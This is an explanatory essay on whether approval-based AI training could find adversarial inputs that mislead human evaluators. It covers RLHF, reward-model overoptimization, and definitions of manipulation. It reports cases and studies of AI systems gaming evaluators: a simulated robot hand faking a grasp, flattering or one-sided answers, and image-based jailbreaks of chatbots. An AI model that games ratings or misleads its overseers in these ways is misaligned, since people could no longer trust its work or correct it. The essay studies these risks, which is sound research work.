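# Whether Human Evaluators Have Adversarial Inputs That Capable AI Could Discover

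## Adversarial examples and training on human approval

An adversarial input is one that a search has selected because it makes a judge err, though the judge does well on ordinary inputs. In machine learning, the best-known cases are inputs that fool image classifiers, which researchers call adversarial examples. Much AI training rewards a system for output that human evaluators approve of (an evaluator is a person whose judgment developers use to train, rank or approve the system). This training is therefore a search for output that people will approve. If human judgment has weak points like a classifier's, a strong enough search might find them and produce a system that is good at winning approval its work does not deserve.

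### One altered photograph

An attacker can change the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, and cause a network that had labeled the photograph correctly to label it "toaster" with near certainty. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) introduces the problem with an image of this kind.

To make a classifier f mislabel a photograph x, an attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which f(x + δ) is a wrong label. A photograph holds many thousands of pixel values. Each tiny change to one of them moves the network's score a little, and the attacker chooses the changes so that they all move it in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength would usually not change the label.

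How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's internals and so calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the score of the wrong label. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this method on chatbots that accept images as well as text. They started with an image of random pixels and took at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on every system they tried. For example, one chatbot wrote something polite when asked for a vile letter to a neighbor, but wrote a page of abuse when the altered image was attached to the request.

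In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target's answers. The attacker can use trial and error, or train a copy that imitates the target and use the copy's internals to find inputs that fool it. Those inputs may also fool the original, which is called transfer. Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, use the terms slightly differently. They call an attacker who can query the target "gray box" and reserve "black box" for one who has only a general idea of how the target works.

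Gleave and McLean raise the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, which are merely harder to find because human experiments are costly and the brain is opaque. A person is a black box to an attacker, who can ask questions but cannot read from the brain which change of wording would change a verdict. Each question also takes up someone's attention.

Adversarial inputs are harder to search for in text than in images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter but can't adjust a word by a similarly small amount. When Carlini and colleagues tried attacks using text alone, the methods then available mostly failed. To find out whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on GPT-2, an older language model, in which brute force had already found a working prompt. The better of the two attacks still failed in almost 90% of these cases.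 A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no adversarial input exists, and the same is true of an experiment that tries to mislead people and fails.

### How approval training works

Approval training is any method that rewards a model for outputs people rate highly. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works roughly as follows.

1. A language model that has already learned from a large body of text writes two responses to the same request.
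2. An evaluator reads both and marks the better one. Developers who pay people to do this call them raters.
3. The developers collect many such comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each response a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability: the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means the rater should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.
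4. The original model, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy, then practices against the reward model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.
5. In some versions raters compare the new responses too, and the developers update the reward model before going on.

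*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the same loop for agents in general, game players and robots included.

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, but in the third step the policy trains against the reward model, a network that predicts those ratings. It can do this as often as computing resources allow, on responses that no person ever reads. The reward model in effect serves as the imitation copy used in a black-box attack, though its makers built it for an innocent purpose. Nobody needs to intend harm, because the "adversary" may, as Gleave and McLean note, simply be the ordinary procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

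### Three quantities that can come apart

It is easy to confuse what the people in charge want, what evaluators rate highly, and what the reward model predicts evaluators will rate highly.

Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of a long bridge inspection report. She needs it to mention the corroded bearing on page 31. A rater with five minutes and no engineering training prefers the summary that reads well and sounds confident, which is often but not always the accurate one. A reward model fitted to thousands of such choices may have learned that raters like headings and short paragraphs, and may give a high score to a tidy page with no useful content.

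The empty page exploits an error in the reward model. Any rater who sees it will reject it, so a new round of comparisons helps correct the model. The fluent summary that leaves out the bearing instead exploits the rater, who approves it. That approval goes into the next batch of data, and the reward model learns to predict the rater's mistaken preference more accurately. More ratings of this kind make the reward model agree more closely with the raters, but don't improve the raters' judgment of the bridge.

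Gleave and McLean see two ways RLHF can fail. Corrective feedback helps when the reward model keeps training alongside the policy, but the policy may find new flaws in the reward model faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to trick the people themselves. In one of several small, early cases of tricking people, a simulated robot hand won approval by placing itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. When an optimized system gets high scores for poor work, the result is direct evidence about human judgment only if a person looking at that work would also have approved it. Otherwise, it shows a flaw in the reward model and is at best indirect evidence about human judgment.

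The term "what is really wanted" is also hard to define. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes the target as behavior in accordance with the user's intentions, and contrasts it with degenerate solutions such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. This is clear enough when a hidden fact settles the matter, as with the bearing, but it is much less obvious what standard would show an evaluator to be wrong about a moral argument or a piece of advice.

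### How the comparison with people arose

The worry about human evaluators grew out of a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Many copies of a careful human overseer, or of a model imitating one, would divide up problems too large for any one of them and solve the pieces together. *Universality and security amplification* distinguishes two ways this could fail. One copy might lapse by chance, say on one day in a million, and a large group can outvote it. But some situations might make the overseer go wrong every time, and Christiano calls these attacks. His example is a clever argument that would persuade every copy who saw it to sabotage the collaboration.

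Christiano also guessed how rare such attacks are. Ten people each writing a question every thirty seconds would produce about two million questions a year, and he suspected that a little deliberate selection would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. A team could therefore test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed overseer. He would be surprised if they did. He felt "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰ questions and did not know where in between the trouble would start. No experiment supports these numbers, but they usefully frame the problem as how much searching it takes to find a bad input. They also leave a lot of room for concern, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸ two-word phrases and close to 10³⁰ seven-word phrases, according to William Saunders, who wrote an explanation of the scheme.

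Saunders described the danger as a single input that corrupts one overseer, who then passes it on to the others. It might be a misleading philosophical argument, a piece of blackmail or, in his words, "a human adversarial example". He thought Christiano wanted strict limits on how much any one overseer sees because of this danger. A post by Saunders, apparently this one, won $2,000 in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, a contest discussed from March to May 2018, so the exchange dates from that spring or earlier.

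Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued with Christiano about these matters, generalized the comparison later that year in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, posted on December 16, 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). He wrote that machine learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and with distributional shift, meaning inputs unlike those they trained on. He saw no apparent reason to expect human value functions, by which he meant whatever in a person judges a situation good or bad, to be free of similar problems. He argued that even a well-meaning AI could therefore do damage. In helping people find what they most like, it might in effect search for adversarial examples to their values, or it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

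On his account, hostile systems would also have an advantage in training. It is easy to measure whether a manipulation has worked by checking what the target now believes or does, and anything easy to measure is easy to train for. Defense requires telling manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to score that.

Another researcher objected to the post that people can reason explicitly and often know when they are out of their depth, so they may recognize an adversarial input. The researcher added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one humans evolved in, whereas classifiers can fail on images almost identical to their training data. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and deliberate reasoning check each other, and that this may be enough to stop manipulation by other humans most of the time. He doubted that it would hold against much heavier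 optimization, and pointed to cults and conspiracy theories as cases where it had already failed against human effort. The disagreement depends on which view of human judgment is right. Wei Dai had come to see a small region of sensible behavior surrounded by a great deal of bad behavior, while the more familiar view is of a generally sound system with a few rare bugs. Neither side had experiments on evaluators to cite, although vision scientists were starting to test altered images on people. The *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, a reading list on the essayist Gwern's website, includes two such papers from 2018.

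Gleave and McLean, writing for the research nonprofit FAR.AI in March 2023, extended this concern to any exploitable helper system. They write that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use a second system to train or check it, and fail if the main system exploits that helper. They rate the risk by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. They consider RLHF high risk because training maximizes the helper's score. The risk is much lower for imitation learning, where the main system is trained to match demonstrations and gains little from fooling the helper.

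The main evidence in FAR.AI's essay that capable helpers remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a program that plays better than any human, yet researchers, including some from FAR.AI, used less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo to train an opponent that beat a superhuman version of it 97% of the time. The exploit also worked against two other Go programs. This seriously weakens the hope that weak points disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task. It is less clear how far this applies to human evaluators, because the helpers in the essay are machines, the opponent could play KataGo any number of times, and a person who suspects a trick can stop and ask a colleague.

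### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that human evaluators have adversarial inputs has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that some inputs reliably defeat careful human judgment, and that a capable AI could find them. Most people who see such an input get it wrong, even if they have time, take the task seriously and perhaps know that something may be trying to mislead them. Christiano's clever argument is a case of the strong form. The weak form is only that optimizing for approval raises the rate of ordinary errors. Raters skim, trust a confident tone and miss the bug on line 200, so a system trained on their verdicts ends up producing more of whatever they tend to miss.

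The weak form is much more plausible and may be harmful enough to matter. A system that gets faulty work past inspection twice as often is a problem even if an afternoon of checking would expose every fault.

The two also call for different remedies. If raters each wrongly accept a bad answer 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of five will accept it less than 1% of the time. But if the answer itself misleads them, all five will err together, and their vote will be little more reliable than one rater's judgment. Real errors fall somewhere in between, since raters who work under the same time pressure tend to miss the same things. More time, better tools and some training should reduce those shared errors. These measures would, by definition, do much less against an input that fits the strong form.

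So the same result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for the other. If hurried raters accept more wrong answers after a model has trained on their approval, that directly supports the weak form. It would begin to support the strong form if the raters had ample time and a good reason to check, and the same outputs still fooled nearly all of them. An image that misleads people who see it for a fraction of a second tells us something about vision, but very little about whether an engineer reading a report could be misled. Failed attempts to mislead careful people count against the strong form only to the extent that the search was thorough, and a human team trying a few hundred messages searches far less than a training run does.

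## What counts as an adversarial input to human judgment

Both the strong and the weak claim assume that someone can tell when an evaluator has erred. This is easy with an image classifier, because people can look at the photograph and see a cat. When the evaluator is a person, another person's label can't be used in the same way to show that the judgment was wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that if "adversarial" meant causing a judgment that departs from human opinion, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans. The paper instead requires that the input cause a mistake, which must then be identified by something other than human opinion.

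One experiment with photographs had a way to identify mistakes in human judgment. It started from a picture that people had labeled a cat and altered it slightly, on the assumption that the change was too small to make it a picture of anything else. Participants saw the altered picture for about 63 milliseconds, while a person with unlimited time would still call it a cat. Anyone who answered "dog" had therefore made a mistake. This method requires an unaltered original and someone better placed to judge than the participants. A chatbot's answer usually has no unaltered original, and for many questions it isn't clear who is better placed to judge.

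A misled judge can also be hard to tell from one who has correctly noticed a change. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist such attacks. To change the label, the attack had to erase part of the loop of a 9, which left a 7 or a 4. A person who now reads the digit as a 7 is right. Similarly, an evaluator who changes her mind after reading an AI's argument may have been tricked or may have learned something.

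Three invented cases help to test the possible standards:

- An evaluator approves a twelve-page proof in which one step divides by a quantity that can be zero.
- A town councillor asks a chatbot whether to build a bypass. Every sentence of the reply is true, but it leaves out the main costs. She rates the reply highly and decides in favor of the road.
- A man describes his plan to leave his job and open a restaurant. The chatbot praises the plan, he enjoys the praise and rates it highly, and a year later he regrets having listened.

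### Candidate reference judgments

A reference judgment is the standard that makes an evaluator's verdict right or wrong. The simplest is a known answer. If a mathematician planted the bad step in the proof, she knows that anyone who approved the proof made an error. Wen and others used known answers to test whether language models learn to mislead raters. But nobody has an answer key for the bypass, and developers most need human oversight where they don't have the answers themselves. Researchers dispute whether anyone can measure an error rate without known answers. Checking answers alone also misses evaluators who reach the right conclusion because of a bad argument.

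Experts with unlimited time would probably catch the division by zero. They would also notice the missing costs, but they might still disagree about the road, since some care more about traffic and others about the farmland. The more serious problem is that an input that defeats careful human judgment, as the strong claim requires, might also defeat the experts, and the comparison would then show no error.

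For questions of value, it seems natural to use the same person's verdict after more time, more facts and some help as the standard. This suits the restaurant case, where the man ends up disagreeing with his earlier self. It resembles the view in ethics that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that this view is open to charges of circularity and indeterminacy, and that it is poorly suited to provide an authoritative standard unless certain strong empirical assumptions hold. In the councillor's case, someone has to choose which facts she gets, in what order, and who counts as helping, and two reasonable choices might lead her to opposite conclusions.

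The longer reflection may also be biased. Suppose the councillor spends a month studying the bypass with the same chatbot, and every answer leaves out the same costs. She ends the month more confident, and her considered verdict matches her first one. To rule this out, we'd have to keep bad influences out of her reflection, but the standard was supposed to tell us which influences are bad.

We can check whether a person's judgments are consistent without knowing the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, so a patient whose choice depends on the wording has made a mistake, even if we can't say which choice was better. We could test the councillor in a similar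 way. If an equally true and equally selective case against the bypass would have turned her against it, the selection of facts decided her view. The test doesn't work for the proof, because the evaluator accepts it however we phrase the question. Inconsistency is good evidence of a weak point, but consistency is poor evidence against one, because people who are thoroughly misled also give stable answers.

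The last candidate test is to explain to the person how the influence worked and ask whether they endorse it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar test for systems that recommend content, asking users whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has occurred. The evaluator of the proof would certainly object once told about the bad step. The councillor would object too, unless she had asked for the case in favor. But influence can also make people approve of it. The man with the restaurant plan might say that same evening that encouragement was just what he needed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives evidence of this problem. Chatbot conversations that it flagged as potentially disempowering received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. Ratings were lower where there were signs that users had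 acted on distorted advice or value judgments, and in those conversations users often expressed regret. The result therefore depends on when someone asks. The test also requires an accurate account of the influence, which even a system's designers may be unable to give.

### Manipulation, axis by axis

Writers on manipulation look at how the influence worked as well as whether the verdict was wrong. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They describe four properties a definition might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

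A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Approval training nearly always contains such a path, because a rating depends on what the rater believes about the output. The incentive is therefore present in all three cases, and would also be present if the system answered honestly. The incentive alone doesn't determine what a system does. Training may fail to find the behavior that increases reward, and an untrained system could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by chance.

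Intent, in their sense, doesn't require consciousness. A system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. One proposal counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by its own goals and model of the world. Researchers can't easily determine a language model's goals or its model of the world. Yet without intent, a definition would cover a system that tried something covert and harmful once, while exploring at random. Intent is even harder to establish if manipulation is trickery, an account that *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential in philosophy but rejects. On that account, the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are norms of belief, desire or emotion, so we'd have to know what a chatbot believes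 about norms. For oversight, intent seems the least useful of the four, since the proof is equally wrong whether or not anything planned the bad step.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss but people commonly call them manipulation. Flattery can work openly too. The restaurant man may know that the chatbot praises everyone and enjoy it anyway. It is also unclear whether he would have to be unaware of the particular tactic, the training behind it or the presence of an AI at all.

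Judging whether a system harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The person's earlier state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. An estimate of how they would have changed without the system is more reasonable, but someone has to decide whether "without" means with a rival product, a random choice of content or nothing at all. They also have to decide which changes are bad. If a news feed shifts its readers to the left or the right, no measurement will settle whether that harmed them.

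A more recent Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats such influence as always harmful as a process, even when it fails, whether or not the outcome does further harm. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The choice of definition matters in practice because, in the paper's experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior. A test that counts tactics may therefore flag different systems than a test that measures results.

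### When the standard moves with the interaction

All of these comparisons become harder if the interaction changes what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person may give the same action a high score today and a low one next month.

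In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the first showing at −100 and wants the system never to show them. But that showing would turn him into a believer who scores each further showing at +100 and wants the system always to show them. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

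The system's best choice depends on which Bob does the scoring. If Bob scores each step as it happens, the system scores higher by converting him over any period longer than two steps. If Bob as he is at the end scores everything, the system scores higher by converting him even in one step. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF similar to this second arrangement, since raters compare outputs after reading them, when the outputs may already have influenced their judgment.

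Scoring by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If he had started as a believer, it would favor keeping him a believer, even if he later came to doubt. It can also change people in ways they come to hate. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

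The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective permits only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. The toy examples assume that the reward functions are known exactly, which strengthens the conclusion, because the disagreement remains even with perfect knowledge of what each Bob wants.

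The mathematics can't determine which version of a person is the right judge either. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would side with the later self. Choosing a reference judgment is therefore partly a moral decision.

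### The three cases compared

The table shows when each case counts as adversarial under each standard, assuming that the output was selected by a search and works on most evaluators.

| Standard | Flawed proof | One-sided case for the bypass | Flattery about the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Yes | No answer to check | No answer to check |
| Untimed experts | If they find the step | If they agree about the road | If they agree the plan was bad |
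| Same person after time, facts and help | If the help finds the step | If the missing costs change her mind | Yes |
| Consistency when reframed | No | If the opposite case would also win her over | If he would advise a friend against the same plan |
| Endorsement once explained | Yes | Unless she asked for one side | Depends on when we ask |
| Incentivized, covert and harmful influence | If someone relies on it | If the hidden omission does harm | If he did not notice the flattery |
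| Deliberate weakening of reasoning | If deliberate | Disputed, since every fact is true | If deliberate |
| Person's preferences at the start | No | If she began opposed | If he wanted blunt advice |
| Person's preferences at the end | No | No | Only once he regrets it |

The standards in the last two rows don't flag the proof because the evaluator's preferences never changed. He wanted a valid proof throughout and mistakenly believed he had one. Standards designed to detect unwanted influence can therefore miss plain errors, and checking against a known answer detects plain errors but not flattery. Researchers who report that "humans were misled" need to name their standard, because the same conversation might not count as misleading under another. For the bypass and the restaurant, evidence of an error would be more convincing if it met two standards with different weaknesses, such as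 inconsistency under reframing and later regret.

### Ordinary mistakes, known biases and persuasion

An input that causes an error by one of these standards is adversarial only if a search selected it for that error and the error is reliable. If a tired evaluator overlooks a sign error that most others would catch, or that she would catch herself tomorrow, she has made an ordinary mistake.

Selection alone can make ordinary mistakes look like exploits. If five raters each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a wrong proof, the chance that all five accept it is 1 in 100,000. A search through 100,000 wrong proofs will find, on average, one that all five accept, but each member of a new panel would still have only a 10% chance of accepting it. If most of the new panel accept it too, something about the proof is misleading people. An experiment should therefore show the selected outputs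 to people whose ratings weren't used to select them.

A known bias is a general tendency that exists whether or not anyone searches for ways to exploit it. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a long answer isn't adversarial just because it benefits from that preference. The bias becomes part of an exploit when a search finds a way to use it to win approval repeatedly, for example by padding wrong answers until raters accept them. The search doesn't need to discover anything new about psychology, since it can combine three or four familiar weaknesses in a way no rater has seen before.

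Legitimate persuasion is harder to separate from adversarial input, because good arguments also convince people reliably, and a search for convincing text will select some of them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which openly argues for a position that people can judge on its merits, from manipulation, which covertly pursues an objective they have not agreed to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that avoids scrutiny. Disclosure alone isn't enough to make this distinction for paid raters, who generally know that a developer will train a model on their approval but may still accept the flawed proof.

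A more direct test is whether the system's success depends on being right. The system argues for a true answer and then, to different people, for a false one. If it wins equally often, its arguments are persuasive for reasons unrelated to the truth. If it wins far more often with the true answer, the evaluators' reasoning is at least partly helping them tell true from false. This test again needs a known answer, and it can be too strict about how people are persuaded. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give a smoker no new information and yet don't seem clearly manipulative. A smoker who quits because of such a picture has done so without a new reason, but by most of the standards in the table he has not made an error.

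## The argument that optimizing for approval finds evaluators' errors

The argument that approval training will find adversarial inputs has four premises:

1. Evaluators err systematically somewhere. Most of them would rate certain outputs higher than those outputs deserve, and would do so again tomorrow.
2. Approval training searches through possible outputs and favors the ones with the highest ratings.
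3. The search reaches some of the outputs that evaluators overrate.
4. Correct responses to the same requests don't get ratings as high.

If all four are true, training makes misleading outputs more common, even if nobody wants them and the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

The first premise is hard to deny if it covers ordinary weaknesses such as a liking for confident prose. The strong claim makes the much bigger assumption that some errors survive careful checking. Approval training satisfies the second premise by definition. Most disagreement is about how far the search gets and whether correct responses can score as well as overrated ones.

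### Picking the best of n answers

A simple way to optimize for ratings is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a judge keeps the one it rates highest. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong but looking better to the judge than any right answer. The judge keeps a wrong answer whenever the batch contains one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for one answer, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, even though neither the model nor the judge changes.

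Suppose some right answers look as good as the convincing wrong ones and are ten times as common. Of the answers tied for first place, 1 in 11 is wrong, so the judge keeps a wrong answer about 9% of the time, however many candidates there are. If those right answers look even slightly better, the judge keeps a convincing wrong answer only when the batch contains none of those right answers. The chance of that peaks at just under 4% with nine candidates and then falls toward zero.

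| Candidates | Wrong answer kept if it looks best of all | If equally convincing right answers are ten times as common | If those right answers look slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.1% | under 0.01% |

The result therefore depends on whether a true answer can earn as much approval as a false one. A good writer could summarize the bridge report in a way that reads well and also mentions the corroded bearing. True answers are at a disadvantage when they are unwelcome or uncertain, as when a patient hoping for a cure prefers a confident "yes" to an accurate "perhaps". False answers can also take whatever form raters like without having to fit the facts.

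The balance between right and wrong answers is worse on tasks that are too hard for the model, because it writes few or no right answers. If convincing wrong answers are ten times as common as equally convincing right ones, the judge picks a wrong one about 91% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because people also have the most trouble checking an AI's work on hard tasks.

### Ordinary and induced distributions

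Testing the judge in this example on single, unselected answers would show that 1% of them are misleading. That is the correct rate for the ordinary distribution, the mix of inputs evaluators would see if nobody optimized against them. The rate is 63% in the induced distribution, the mix they see after the optimization. A low error rate on the ordinary distribution is weak evidence of a low error rate on the induced one.

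Best-of-n sampling limits how much more often evaluators misjudge winning answers than ordinary ones. An answer can win only if the model writes it, and sampling n answers makes that at most n times as likely as sampling one. If evaluators misjudge a share ε of ordinary outputs, they misjudge at most a share nε of the winners. With a hundred candidates, someone who errs on one ordinary output in a million would err on at most one winner in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the model that the last update produced, so small shifts accumulate.

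Developers can sample from the trained system to see the induced distribution, but they need a reference judgment to measure how often evaluators err on it. The distinction also affects a debate protocol, described later, that tolerates errors on a small share of questions, because its guarantee depends on which mix of questions that share is measured over.

### Approval training as a black-box attack

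Approval training has the same parts as a black-box attack that uses a model trained to imitate the target. Each human rating is a query, the reward model is the imitation, and the policy's training is the search. An exploit transfers if an output that the reward model scores too highly also gets undeserved approval from people.

Exploits of the reward model could plausibly work on human raters too, because the model learns raters' mistakes along with their sound preferences, as with the bridge report. The model will also have quirks that no person shares, and exploits of those won't transfer. The training experiments in a later section address how often exploits transfer to real raters.

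Human verdicts can guide the search even if they never enter the training data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that developers create some optimization pressure to pass a test when they use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. The same happens when a company releases whichever of five model versions a human reviewer liked best. The pressure is far weaker than in training, since a handful of such decisions selects among very few candidates.

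### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they simulated the rater with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences from those labels. They then optimized a language model's outputs against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

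They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one, averaged over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and about 10 for 60,000.

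Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, followed two formulas:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The gold score first rises, because the proxy is a fairly good guide to it, and then falls as the optimized outputs come to depend on the proxy's mistakes. It peaks at d = α/2β under the first formula and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) under the second and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

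These curves show errors in a model of the rater, though they are often cited as evidence about human feedback. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases where labelers choose options that only appear to match what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also did not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating the proxy, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that are. The researchers could see the gold score peak, whereas a developer whose own raters are being misled sees ratings that keep going up.

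Later work found the same pattern even in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

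Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. With a KL of at most K, the gain over the starting model can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

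where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best that training can do is pick the best of those 2M, and the expected best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. √log M grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data, so more ratings help, but slowly. The theory also implies that the useful amount of optimization increases by only about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles. They leave testing with human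 preferences to future work.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of this argument, an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective that scores outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. An untrained coding agent at an electricity company, for example, would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out the grid. A sufficiently capable agent, however, brings about a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. As on Gao and colleagues' curve, results improve and then worsen, but here they worsen to catastrophe. The proof's relevance depends on how well its conditions hold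 in practice, and current training falls well short of exact maximization.

### Slow ratings and unreadable brains

Even if evaluators have exploitable errors, the search may be too weak to find them, because people judge answers slowly. In Gao and colleagues' largest experiment, proxy reward models ranked 60,000 candidate answers to a single request. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 500 hours. But a reward model saves this time by judging answers in a person's place, and it doesn't need many ratings to become useful. In that study, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and all of them improved with more data after that. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing about flattery, salesmanship and fraud, so it doesn't have to learn what people fall for from ratings alone.

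The scarcity of ratings still offers some protection against rare exploits. If a certain kind of argument misleads everyone but appears only once in ten million outputs, 300,000 comparisons will probably contain no example of it, and the reward model would have to infer the weakness from milder cases. A preference for confident answers, by contrast, shows up in the first few thousand comparisons. The slowness of collecting human ratings is therefore a stronger objection to the strong claim than to the weak one.

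Rarity is less of an obstacle once a search has a direction to follow. Making a model always produce an output that it originally produced with probability p takes log(1/p) nats of KL divergence. That is 14 nats for a one-in-a-million output, and 69 for one in 10³⁰, the number of questions about which Christiano felt "pretty unsafe". The reinforcement learning runs in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) went past 200. Training can therefore move a model far enough to reach such rare outputs, if the ratings improve gradually along the way. This doesn't show that those runs found any, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its score, and Gao and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

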